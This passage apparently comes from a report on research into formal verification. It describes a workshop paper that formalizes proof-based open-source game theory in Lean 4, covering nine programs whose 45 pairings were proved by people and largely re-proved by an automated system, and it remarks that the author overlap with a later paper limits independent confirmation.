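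*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes an earlier formalization of limited agents. Levine's bibliography lists it as a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) workshop paper by five of the six people who wrote the later paper. It covers nine programs, which form 45 pairings if each program also plays itself. People first proved all 45 outcomes, and an automated system then proved 40 of them again without help. This is the system that Levine credits with writing cooperation proofs.

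The workshop paper claims the first Lean 4 formalization of proof-based open-source game theory, and the later paper claims the first formalization of the version with limited resources. The two formalizations should not count as independent confirmations, since the teams overlap almost entirely. The later paper does not cite the earlier one, so it is unclear how much code they share.
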